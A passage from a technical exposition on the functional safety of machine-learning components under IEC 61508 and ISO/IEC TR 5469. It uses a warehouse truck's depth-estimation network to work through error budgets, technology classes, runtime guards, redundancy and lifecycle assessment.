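Engineers can estimate the share of bit flips that are dangerous by fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose and observe the effect. Clause 9.4.4 also recommends this method. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) injects faults separately into stored weights and intermediate results to distinguish damage to the model from damage to the computation. Engineers cannot try every flip with every test image on a modern network, so they take samples. *TreeFI* (2026) reduces the number of injections by taking into account the value each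 flip corrupts, which strongly influences the effect. On average, it needed 44.9 times fewer injections than the usual sampling for intermediate results and 11.2 times fewer for weights.

Most such studies count changed classifications, but the truck's engineers should count missed stops, and they have to inject faults into the version of the network that runs on the truck. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer weight changes it by at most 128 steps because it has no exponent, whereas a flip in a 32-bit floating-point weight can make it jump to 10³⁶. Results for 32-bit weights therefore do not apply to a quantised version.

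Once engineers know which weights are critical, they can protect them. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes storing three copies of only those weights and taking a majority vote. This corrects a bit flip in one copy but not an error in the multiplication that follows. For computation errors, TR 5469 mentions repeating the calculation and voting on the results.

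### Images that arrive in a different form

A network also depends on software that prepares its inputs. Suppose the truck's developers train on images from which they first remove a border, keeping the central 87.5% of the height, and then enlarge the result to the original 480 rows. Feet in row 360 of the camera image move to row 377. Training on these images gives the rule

distance in metres = 4.70 − 0.00875 × row

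which correctly places the person at 1.40 m. If the programmers of the truck's software forget to remove the border, the rule receives row 360 and calculates 4.70 − 3.15 = 1.55 m. The truck drives on. The model passed its tests on images from the training software, and the arithmetic on the truck is also correct.

*MLModelScope* (2020) found that omitting the crop changed the accuracy of image classifiers by between 1.45% and 7.5%. *SysNoise* (2023) examined differences that are harder to see, testing more than 20 networks with four programs for decoding compressed images and eleven resizing methods. The decoders produce slightly different pixels from the same file, partly because some use a faster approximation. The study also varied colour conversion, number formats and details of some operations inside the networks. Such mismatches reduced performance by up to 9.97% in classification and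 10.67% in object detection. Training on artificially varied or deliberately misleading images, two common ways of making networks more robust, helped little.

A back-to-back test can easily miss these faults if testers give both versions of the network the same decoded image, because this skips the step that differs. The comparison has to start from the camera's raw data, with each version using its own preparation software. Responsibility may also be split, since different standards can apply to the network and to the software that prepares its inputs, as they do for road vehicles.

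### Dividing the permitted error

The truck has a margin of 0.10 m for a person at 1.40 m, and all these steps draw on it. To divide it, engineers can follow one image through the development process. Let d be the true distance and m the estimate of the trained network in its original framework. Let p be the estimate of the same network with the truck's preparation software, q the estimate after quantisation and a the result on the truck's computer. Then

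a − d = (a − q) + (q − p) + (p − m) + (m − d)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. The total error is at most the sum of the sizes of the four brackets, and each bracket gets its own limit, for example:

| Step | Limit | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, m − d | 0.050 m | Compare with measured distances |
| Image preparation, p − m | 0.010 m | Prepare the same raw images in both ways |
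| Quantisation, q − p | 0.020 m | Run both versions on the same prepared images |
| Compilation and processor, a − q | 0.001 m | Compare with the uncompiled quantised network |
| Reserve | 0.019 m | – |

Only the first comparison requires true distances. When the total is too large, the brackets show which step caused the excess. Developers can allocate any unused part of compilation's share to quantisation. The 0.15 m error from the missing crop would exceed the second limit.

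The four error limits add up to 0.081 m. Engineers sometimes combine errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 0.055 m. This is unsafe for the truck because the method suits independent errors that vary at random, and a wrong crop or a rounded weight may push the estimate in the same direction every time.

A single bit flip can cause an error of any size, so bit flips do not fit into this budget. They belong in a second budget, which limits the dangerous failures per hour of the weight memory, processor, camera and brakes combined.

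### Testing what actually runs

A budget covers only the steps that someone has listed, so developers also have to test the complete combination on the truck's own computer. Clause 9.4.2 of TR 5469 names three test set-ups and suggests running the same scenarios in all of them. In a model-in-the-loop test, the trained network runs on a developer's computer. A software-in-the-loop test uses the software intended for the truck, and a hardware-in-the-loop test adds the truck's computer. If a simulated worker is safe in the first set-up but not in the second, the fault probably lies in compression, compilation or image preparation. If the failure appears only in the third, developers should look first at the hardware or its driver software.

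The hardware test should feed in raw camera data, use the same number of images per call as in service, and run for hours without a restart. Otherwise it may miss the mismatched inputs, the changed order of addition and the compiler bugs that depend on earlier calls. The developers also have to record the versions of the weights, the compiler, the libraries and the driver, because the results apply only to that combination.

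Tests of the whole combination cannot replace separate tests of the components. They require known distances, take too long to cover millions of images, and can pass because two errors cancel each other out. But only they cover components that nobody had identified as separate, such as a resize function that a programmer replaced to save two milliseconds.

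## How much may depend on the AI part: technology classes, usage levels and guards

Supporting SIL 2 for the truck's protective stop would take 342 years of failure-free driving, however carefully the developers record which weights, compiler and processor they tested. Developers without that evidence can still use the network if less depends on it. Clause 6 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) gives a scheme for deciding how much may depend on an AI element, based on its role in a safety function and how far known methods can show it to be safe.

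### Roles and known methods

The usage level describes the role. The warehouse examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions | The depth network triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network listens to the brakes and reports wear |
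| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the protective stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A program suggests test scenes to the developers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner sends the truck through busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to prevent any effect | A network on its own computer counts pallets |

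The technology class describes whether suitable methods exist for making an AI element safe. Engineers can develop and review a Class I element with existing functional safety standards. For a Class II element, these standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. For a Class III element, no known methods close this gap. The methods must ensure that the element has certain properties. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists some of the properties that IEC 61508-3 links to its techniques, including simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test.

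Table 1 of TR 5469 combines the two gradings. For Class I, existing standards apply at every usage level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, developers need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they assemble from existing standards and the report's own clauses on data, testing and architecture. For Class III at the same levels, no adequate methods were known when the report was published in January 2024, according to the table. At level D the class makes no difference, because engineers can use existing methods to show that the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

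Classes apply to individual elements, not to whole products. The library that computes the truck's convolutions can be in Class I while the trained network that uses it is in Class II. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that nine of ten elements are in Class I even when a person's safety depends mainly on the tenth.

### Five cases

The truck's simple rule, distance = 5.0 − 0.010 × row, is in Class I as long as someone can check its two numbers against the camera's height and angle. If nobody knows how the camera was mounted, reviewers can check the rule only against measured distances, as they would a network, and Class II fits better.

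A decision tree with thousands of nodes is harder to review. Its if-statements are ordinary code, and a reviewer can understand each threshold but not thousands of them together. A program can still check the whole tree. Suppose the tree has 4,000 end points and decides whether the truck should stop based on its speed and the measured distance. Each end point covers a rectangle of distances and speeds, so a program can confirm within seconds that no rectangle marked "drive on" includes a distance too short for the truck to stop at that speed. This is the kind of additional method that Class II requires. It works because distance and speed have a physical meaning. A tree that works directly on pixels has no such condition to check and resembles the depth network.

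TR 5469 refers to Annex B for examples of requirement sets. Annex B includes the truck, so TR 5469 evidently treats the depth network as Class II. That is defensible for a modest safety target. At SIL 3, however, the same network is in Class III in practice, because one truck would need 3,420 years of failure-free driving to support the target and nobody has another way to support it.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "take this pallet to gate 4" directly into movements. Both this kind of model and a large language model belong in Class III when used as the basis of a protective stop, partly because of their size, but also because nobody can list the acceptable responses to every sentence in every scene. The depth network's developers can at least state by how much it may overestimate a distance. A vision-language-action model may still drive the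 truck at usage level C or D if a separate stop protects people.

The table can also be too strict for language models. A language model that writes code for the protective stop is a Class III tool at level B1, for which the table offers no methods. But its output is ordinary source code, which engineers can review and test under IEC 61508 as they would a new colleague's code. Whether the code is acceptable then depends on its class and the quality of the review. This argument fails if nobody can review the tool's output, for example if it is the weights of another network.

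The table excludes systems that learn in operation from levels A to C. Clause 8.2 is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before such use. The table's rule is better because every update creates an untested model, but it is hard to satisfy. Ladkin points out that if an adaptive flight controller gives a wrong command, any safety function has to intervene between the controller and the actuators. For NASA's F-15 with damaged control surfaces, there may have been no conventional controller that could have taken over.

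From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither this regulation nor the EU's AI Act defines the term. A manufacturer might argue that the truck's network stopped evolving when training ended, so the requirement doesn't apply. The paper takes the requirement to cover safety components that use machine learning. A manufacturer would be wise to plan on that reading, especially as the paper also mentions a possible shortage of assessors.

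### Weak points of the scheme

A technology's class can change when new verification methods appear, even if the technology itself stays the same. Before 2017, verification tools could not handle networks as large as those of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Reluplex then proved properties of these networks without any change to their weights. This is partly a strength, because the scheme doesn't exclude a technology forever. But a class is meaningful only with a date and a list of methods, and two assessors who know different methods may assign the same technology to different classes.

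Clause 10.2.5 also allows developers to use statistical evidence in justifying Class III technology, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in Table 1 that no adequate methods are known for that class. The clause has some merit for a low target, since the 30 failure-free tests that support SIL 1 for a seldom-needed function are equally valid evidence for any class. However, IEC 61508 normally also requires evidence of how the developers avoided systematic failures, which these tests do not provide. The two passages are compatible if statistical evidence can support the case for a Class III element but is not sufficient alone, and TR 5469 should have stated this.

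Neither grading depends on how severe an accident would be. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes how engineers in the car industry combine three grades of severity, four of exposure and three of controllability to decide how much assurance a function needs. TR 5469 leaves this assessment to the hazard and risk analysis, so a network that prevents minor bruises and one that prevents deaths can both be at level A1.

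The usage level can mislead even as a measure of reliance. Suppose the truck's brakes develop a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, and a diagnostic network at level A2 detects 90% of these faults early enough for a technician to repair them. One fault in a million hours remains, which is at the limit for SIL 2. If the network detects only half of the faults, five in a million hours remain, and the stop qualifies only for SIL 1. The stop therefore depends heavily on the network, even though the network makes no automated decisions. According to a note in TR 5469, the assessment of level A2 can change with the role of the diagnosis.

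### Grading by integrity level instead

Other proposals start from the safety integrity level (SIL). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the control system as a black box when determining the SIL. If failing to detect a person leads to the same injury, the function needs the same SIL whether it uses relays, a program or a neural network. This is right, but it sets only the target, not how developers can show they have met it.

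*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) outlines how new tables, like those in IEC 61508, could fill the gap by prescribing measures for each kind of AI and each SIL. The new measures should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for ordinary software at the same SIL. This is hard to test because nobody has measured how effective the traditional measures are. The paper also describes the SIL concept as generally insufficient for autonomous systems, whose safety functions have to respond to complex situations, and proposes structured safety arguments for them.

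*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) combines the SIL with the complexity of the task to give an "AI-SIL", which guides the choice of development and verification measures. In this method, complexity depends on the entropy of the inputs (roughly, how varied and unpredictable they are) and on how loosely an input determines the right output. In the truck example, the simple rule receives one of 480 row numbers, so its input entropy is at most log₂ 480 ≈ 8.9 bits. A 640 × 480 image with 256 brightness levels can contain up to 2.5 million bits, although real images contain far fewer because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

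An AI-SIL is more stable than a technology class because it would not change when someone publishes a better verification tool. But a stable grade can also make it hard to see that no adequate measures exist for it. Developers need both the SIL, to determine how much evidence a function needs, and the class, to see whether anyone knows how to obtain that evidence.

Usage levels could also be based on autonomy. The British nuclear regulator's characterisation of AI, ONR (2026), includes proposed autonomy levels. TR 5469 reproduces a similar scale, from systems fully controlled by an operator to systems that change their own goals, but does not derive usage levels from it. Autonomy is at best an indirect measure of risk, because a highly autonomous system may be harmless if a fence keeps people away from it.

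According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways do not currently use AI for functions that lives depend on and that require a higher SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track. The paper contrasts typical accuracy targets for AI models, 80–99%, with the failure rates that SILs permit. The two cannot be compared directly, but the gap is wide. At 30 images per second, a model with 99% accuracy makes errors on 1,080 images an hour.

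### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. It began as a single document. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists that project as deleted on 6 May 2024, and according to Genorma, a separate Part 1 entered the work programme the same day. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The committee draft of Part 3 was open for comment until April 2026.

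The main change is that the specification will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only provides information. According to the German standards body DIN, developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. The scope of Part 1 also adds verification to the development tasks for which developers may use AI. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will discuss how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

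None of the published scopes mentions technology classes or usage levels, so it is uncertain whether Table 1 will keep its present form. The classes will probably remain, since the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for the additional requirements on class II software. Like TR 5469, the scopes also cover conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, which may matter more for the truck than any grade.

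### Guards around the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design as well as testing. They consider such understanding infeasible for AI elements, so they recommend trusting these elements as little as possible and guarding them with simpler components, some of which engineers can build and assess conventionally.

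A guard can monitor the network's inputs and, if the lens is dirty or the aisle is too dark, stop the truck before anyone relies on the distance estimate. But simple limits cannot detect every unfamiliar image, because brightness and posture can each be within their known ranges while the combination is new. An input monitor also cannot catch the network's errors on familiar scenes.

Output monitors check for implausible results. If the truck drives at 2 m/s, a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and the camera takes 30 images per second, the distance shrinks by 0.12 m from one image to the next. An estimate that jumps from 2.1 m to 8.0 m between two images must be wrong, and the monitor can stop the truck. But if the network overestimates the distance to a crouching worker by 6 m from the first image onwards, the estimates fall smoothly and the monitor does not detect the error. The network's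 confidence is not a reliable way to detect such errors either, since TR 5469 notes that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

The value of a monitor depends on the share of dangerous errors it catches. If the network makes a dangerous error in one of 1,000 encounters and the monitor catches 90% of these errors, one goes uncaught in every 10,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90%, the developers must test it on 29 independent dangerous errors, and it must catch all of them. At one error per 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 takes about 29,000 encounters. The developers can provoke errors instead, for instance by corrupting images, but the monitor may find these easier to detect than real ones.

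A limiter restricts what the AI can make the truck do. Suppose an AI system chooses the speed v, and a laser scanner measures the free distance d to the nearest obstacle. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, the truck can stop in time as long as

h = d − 0.2v − v² / 5 ≥ 0

With 1.2 m of free space, the limiter allows 2 m/s, and with 0.4 m it allows 1 m/s. It has to intervene before h falls below zero, because a truck travelling at 2 m/s with 0.4 m left will hit the obstacle whatever the limiter does. While the truck brakes, d and v² / 5 shrink equally fast, so h cannot fall. Control engineers call such an h a barrier function, and they can use it to prove that the truck stays within the safe region without knowing anything about the AI that proposes the speeds.

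The proof depends on the formula's assumptions about the world, including that the obstacle is stationary. If a person walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s during the one second it needs to stop from 2 m/s, the truck needs 2.8 m instead of 1.2 m. A limiter designed for someone stepping out from behind every shelf would make the truck drive very slowly. TR 5469 notes more generally that if the limits are too tight, the system behaves like its limiter and the AI brings no benefit.

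Once a guard has detected a problem, a fallback has to take control. For the truck, cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually enough, but hard braking can throw off a tall load, so the fallback may need to brake more gently, which takes more distance. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so it needs a second controller that can fly it. A person can also be the fallback, but may take over at the wrong moment. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over because he cannot see black ice and doesn't understand why the automatic system is driving so cautiously.

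### Moving the network to a lower level

If the truck's designers assign the protective stop to a conventional laser scanner, the depth network only helps to steer. Its usage level changes from A1 to C, or to D if it cannot affect the stop. Its technology class stays the same because its weights are no better understood than before.

The difference between C and D depends on what the designers assume about the network. If the network would drive at a person once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails on one in 1,000 demands, the rate of collisions is

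10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is at the limit for SIL 2. If retraining makes the network ten times worse, collisions become ten times as frequent. Designers who count on the network's figure of one in 1,000 hours therefore still rely on the network for safety, and it effectively remains at level A1, even if the diagram places it elsewhere. TR 5469 reserves level C for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

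For the truck's safety not to depend on the network, the designers have to assume that the network errs in every encounter. With four encounters an hour, the guard may then fail in at most one of 4 million encounters. This requirement is strict, but manufacturers sell laser scanners certified for SIL 2, and there are established methods for showing that a scanner meets that level. The guard must also act early enough for the truck to stop, and the designers have to include the brakes and every other part the guard needs in its failure rate.

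The network must not be able to disable the guard. If both run on one computer, a network that uses up memory or processor time could delay the stop signal. Separate computers prevent this, and so can a hypervisor, a program that gives each task a fixed share of one machine. A shared power supply is less of a problem if a power failure applies the brakes.

Showing that the guard covers every dangerous situation is usually the hardest part. A typical safety scanner measures distances in one horizontal plane near the floor. It detects legs but may miss a ladder that sticks out at head height. If only the depth network can detect the ladder, the network remains at level A1 for that hazard, even though it is at level D for people on foot. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need to perceive their surroundings, and that this can be difficult without AI. If a guard does use AI,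 that AI element has its own class and usage level, and the designers have to show that it does not share the main network's errors.

### Two networks instead of one

Engineers have long used two channels where one is not dependable enough. Suppose each of two networks misses a person once in 100 demands, and the truck stops if either of them detects the person. If the failures are independent, both miss the person with a probability of

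0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each network's failures have a cause that affects both. Such a shared failure occurs with probability 0.001. The remaining failures have a probability of 0.009 in each network, so the total is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

That is almost eleven times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. On the scale for functions that people seldom need, one network is in the SIL 1 range, two independent networks would reach SIL 3, and the pair with shared failures reaches only SIL 2. Reducing the networks' separate failures hardly helps, because the total would still be 0.001 even if they disappeared. The pair misses fewer people than one network does, but the truck makes almost twice as many needless stops because a false alarm from either network stops it.

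Engineers commonly assume that duplicated hardware components share about a tenth of their failures. Two copies of the same network that receive the same image share 100% of their model errors, so the second copy protects only against hardware faults. For separately trained networks, the shared fraction is somewhere between a tenth and 100%.

Knight and Leveson (1986) investigated the same problem with ordinary programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from one specification, without working together. The researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would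 be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed on two of the inputs.

Redundancy still removed most failures. According to the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Independence would have predicted fewer than one, so multiplying the failure rates would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30. The programmers were students, and professionals might have made fewer mistakes, but that would not make the remaining ones independent.

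Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why separate development does not guarantee separate failures, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If θ(x) is the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x, and p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

probability that two versions both fail = p² + variance of θ

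The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 2% of encounters involve someone crouching in dim light, and separately trained networks each miss half of these people and no one else. Each network then fails in 1% of encounters, as before. Two of them fail together in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of encounters, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

Neural networks seem to share many of their difficult inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared which images different networks classified wrongly. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always coincide. For two networks that each fail with probability p,

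probability that both fail = p² + κ · p · (1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the pair that shares a tenth of its failures has a κ of about 0.1. A κ of 0.5 would raise the probability of a joint failure to 0.005. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks with different architectures made remarkably similar errors, while the errors of networks and people overlapped little more than expected by chance. A difference in the number or arrangement of layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks fail independently.

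Large language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These results measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, but they still weaken the case for using one language model to check another.

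Clause 10.2.4 of TR 5469 recommends diversity in areas including the development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Of these, different sensors are probably the most useful for the truck. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to versions developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can be even rarer than if the versions failed independently. Dim light impairs a camera but not a laser scanner, which supplies its own light, though dust in the air may impair both.

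The functional safety standards also give conditional credit for using two channels. Under IEC 61508, two elements with systematic capability SC 1 can together count as SC 2 if they are sufficiently independent. A network whose developers cannot justify even SC 1 cannot count toward SC 2 in this way, even when combined with a second such network.

Developers can test the two networks together instead of assuming how much their failures overlap. About 2,700 independent demands without a joint failure support, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of 0.0011 on the probability that both networks fail on the same demand. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities gives a limit of 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 such demands to support. Developers should also record which encounters each network misses, even when the other stops the truck, because a cluster of near misses with crouching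 people reveals a shared weakness before both networks fail at once.

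## Assessing both parts through the safety lifecycle

Developers can count the encounters that each network misses only if someone has planned the tests, set the limits and kept the test images out of training. IEC 61508 organises such work in a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases, from concept to disposal. Each phase produces documents that later phases depend on. The truck's protective stop goes through the same phases as a stop built from relays.

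AI developers have their own life cycle standard, ISO/IEC 5338, which describes processes such as data engineering and continuous validation. Annex D of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) maps these processes to the phases of IEC 61508. The first two columns below follow the annex, with some phases grouped together, and the other columns apply them to the truck.

| Phase in IEC 61508 | Processes in ISO/IEC 5338 | Inference algorithm | Model | Both together |
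|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and scope | Business analysis, stakeholder needs, system requirements | Which computers fit on the truck? | Which aisles, people and loads will it meet? | How fast may the truck drive? |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Risk management | What happens if an estimate is late or missing? | Whom might the network place too far away? | How dependable must the stop be? |
| Safety requirements and allocation | Stakeholder needs, system requirements, architecture | Computation error of at most 0.001 m, and a deadline for each image | Error of at most 0.050 m in the operating domain | Total error below 0.10 m, and a division of work between network and guard |
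| Planning | Validation, transition, operation, maintenance | Choose a reference implementation | Reserve people and warehouses for the tests | Fix the pass limits and the number of encounters |
| Software design and development | Knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering, implementation | Write, review and test the code | Collect and label images, train and test the network | Check image preparation and compression |
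| Integration | Integration | Compare results with the reference | Confirm that the truck holds the approved weights | Feed in raw images and check the stop signal |
| Installation and validation | Transition, validation, continuous validation | Measure running time under full load | Check that the warehouse is within the operating domain | Stage encounters and measure the remaining gap |
| Operation | Operation, maintenance | Repeat self-tests and checksums | Monitor drift | Record near misses and needless stops |
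| Modification | Maintenance | Repeat the evidence that new code affects | Repeat the evidence that retraining affects | Test the new combination |

The annex places AI data engineering surprisingly late, only under software design and development, although clause 9.3 of TR 5469 links the data to the hazard and risk analysis. If the truck's developers first think about data in the design phase, they may have paid for images from three warehouses before anyone asks whether a worker might collapse in an aisle. Continuous validation appears only under system safety validation, which takes place before the truck enters service, but it is meant to continue afterwards. Modification corresponds only to the maintenance process, but retraining also repeats data engineering, implementation and validation.

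The text around the mapping makes up for some of this. Both standards allow developers to reorder the work and repeat parts of it, as long as they consider every other phase that the extra work affects.

### When the network misses its target

Engineers often draw the lifecycle as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. Developers who train a model rarely go through the V only once. According to Skoglund and colleagues, they may have to adjust the requirements for an AI system because suitable data are hard to find, because the system does not handle new conditions, or because the evidence is too weak.

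Suppose the truck's network can overestimate distances by up to 0.080 m instead of the permitted 0.050 m. Adding the limits for image preparation, quantisation and computation brings the total to 0.111 m, which exceeds the 0.10 m margin. More training might reduce the error. Otherwise, the designers can lower the top speed from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s, which shortens the stopping distance from 1.20 m to 1.10 m and roughly doubles the margin. A weakness in the model then leads to a change in the concept phase, and the engineers have to check every later document that mentions the speed.

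The training process can also introduce faults. To find them, TR 5469 suggests a process FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), in which engineers go through each step of a process and note what could go wrong, what the effect would be and how they would notice. For the step "label the images", they might list the misplaced measuring laser described earlier, which makes every label 5 cm too short. This analysis takes little effort before training. If the engineers found the mistake only after training, they would have to train and test a new network.

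### From a property to a criterion

TR 5469 uses its three-stage realization principle to derive acceptance criteria for AI elements that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) and output generation (which includes inference). They describe how an AI system works and do not replace the lifecycle.

For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, such as robustness. They break each property down into topics, find methods for each topic and decide which results of those methods are acceptable. The truck's developers might write the following, where the numbers are invented:

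| Stage | Property | Topic | Method | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Robustness | Dust on the lens | Photograph a test chart through more and more dust | The truck stops before contrast falls by 20% |
| Knowledge induction | Specifiability | Quality of the labels | Measure 500 random labels again with another instrument | No label is wrong by more than 0.01 m |
| Output generation | Verifiability | Accuracy of the estimates | Stage encounters with measured distances | No overestimate above 0.05 m within 3 m |

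The check of 500 labels shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of all labels are wrong by more than 0.01 m. Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on which images have the wrong labels. For example, it is too high if all of those images show crouching people.

The criteria also have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. TR 5469 mentions several general principles for judging this. Under ALARP, engineers reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Under GAMAB, a French principle, a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. If the camera replaces a laser scanner, GAMAB requires comparing it with the scanner, and a network that meets all its own criteria could still fail that comparison.

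The second stage produces the model, and the third runs the inference algorithm on it, so a criterion for the third stage tests both parts together. If the truck fails one, the developers need the separate comparisons described earlier to find the cause.

Annex B.3 applies the principle to the truck, with some inconsistencies. It lists transparency as one of six properties but replaces it with explainability when it assigns the properties to stages, even though clause 8.3 distinguishes the two. It also assigns domain shift, a difference between the training environment and the place of use, only to the second and third stages. However, a new camera that produces darker images causes such a shift during data acquisition, where software can also detect it most easily.

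### Testing the verifiability table

The annex works out one property in detail, verifiability in the output stage. The first two columns below summarise the annex's table, and the third lists what the truck's developers would still have to decide.

| Question | "Compliance criteria" in Annex B.3 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How do developers assess the network's performance? | Scores for pixels, images, sequences and data sets | A limit for each score |
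| How does the performance relate to existing safety standards? | Documents that trace the requirements | The accuracy that a protective sensor needs |
| Is the verification itself accurate? | Test plans, independent review, statistics, tool qualification, process FMEA | Which conditions to combine, and what risk of wrongly approving the network is acceptable |
| When is the verification complete? | Test plans, predetermined stopping criteria, process FMEA | The number of encounters and of permitted failures |

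An acceptance criterion needs a limit as well as a score, and even a strict limit can allow a dangerous error. Suppose the developers require 99% of the pixels in every depth image to be accurate to 0.05 m. An image of 640 × 480 pixels may then contain 3,072 wrong pixels. A half-hidden person who fills an area of 40 × 75 pixels covers only 3,000, so the network could place that person at any distance and still meet the requirement.

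A limit for whole images is better, but it does not restrict how the errors are distributed over time. If 99.9% of 10,000 images must be right, ten may be wrong. At 2 m/s and 30 images per second, the truck travels 0.067 m between images. Ten wrong images in ten different encounters delay each stop by at most 0.067 m, whereas ten in a row can delay one stop by 0.67 m. Even one wrong image at the critical moment delays the stop by more than the 0.019 m reserve in the truck's error budget. The designers therefore have to rule out such images or increase the stopping threshold by about 0.05 m.

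The word "predetermined" in the last row matters because changing the test plan after seeing a failure weakens the evidence. As calculated earlier, 299 encounters without a failure support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. A plan that permits one failure needs 473 encounters for the same limit. Suppose a team plans 299, sees one failure and only then switches to the longer plan. A stop that fails in exactly 1% of encounters then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%. The team could have allowed for this only before seeing the result.

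No single limit would suit both a slow warehouse truck and a fast one, and the annex's tables are only examples. But the annex treats the network as Class II because methods are available for each property. The table shows only that developers can measure something relevant, not that the result would be good enough for SIL 2.

### How the car industry divides the work

In cars, ISO 26262 applies to the vehicle function as a whole and to conventional components, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its models. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024) does not cover hazard analysis, because engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle. They then pass safety requirements from the vehicle level to the AI system.

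ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for processes and products, since the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. Its document instead gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. This suits new technology better than the technique tables in IEC 61508, but it relies more on the assessor's judgment. Without a list of highly recommended methods to compare the project with, two assessors may well reach different verdicts on the same network.

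Engineers tried to fit machine learning into the car standards before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) assigns each machine learning activity to a document that ISO 26262 already requires. It argues that a separate standard would take a lot of work and might contradict existing ones. It also starts with the concept phase, whereas an earlier proposal treated the network as a single software unit. Starting early is better because by the time a network is a software unit, other people have already fixed the speed, the camera and the required accuracy.

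Radlak and colleagues also report an earlier finding that 70% of the techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends for software units are usable for machine learning, either directly or after adaptation. They point out that this analysis did not examine how well the techniques catch the new kinds of failure. There can be a large difference between whether a technique is usable and how well it catches these failures. For example, a single image may be enough to achieve full branch coverage.

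In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that AI safety standards for cars covered data and the whole lifecycle less thoroughly than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800, published a month later, includes a lifecycle for data sets that covers safety analysis, requirements, verification, validation and maintenance.

### A battery gauge with a stuck bit

Skoglund and colleagues applied the division between the standards to their battery charge estimator. The estimator is a recurrent neural network that calculates each estimate from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature. Conventional software first scales the measurements to values between 0 and 1. The most dangerous error is an underestimate. If the network estimates the charge at 80% when it is really 95%, the charger may keep charging for too long and overheat the battery.

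The team simulated sensor faults by forcing one bit of an input to stay at 0 or at 1 throughout a discharge. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits of each input, which makes 372 combinations of input, bit and fault. They then compared the resulting estimates with those for unaltered inputs.

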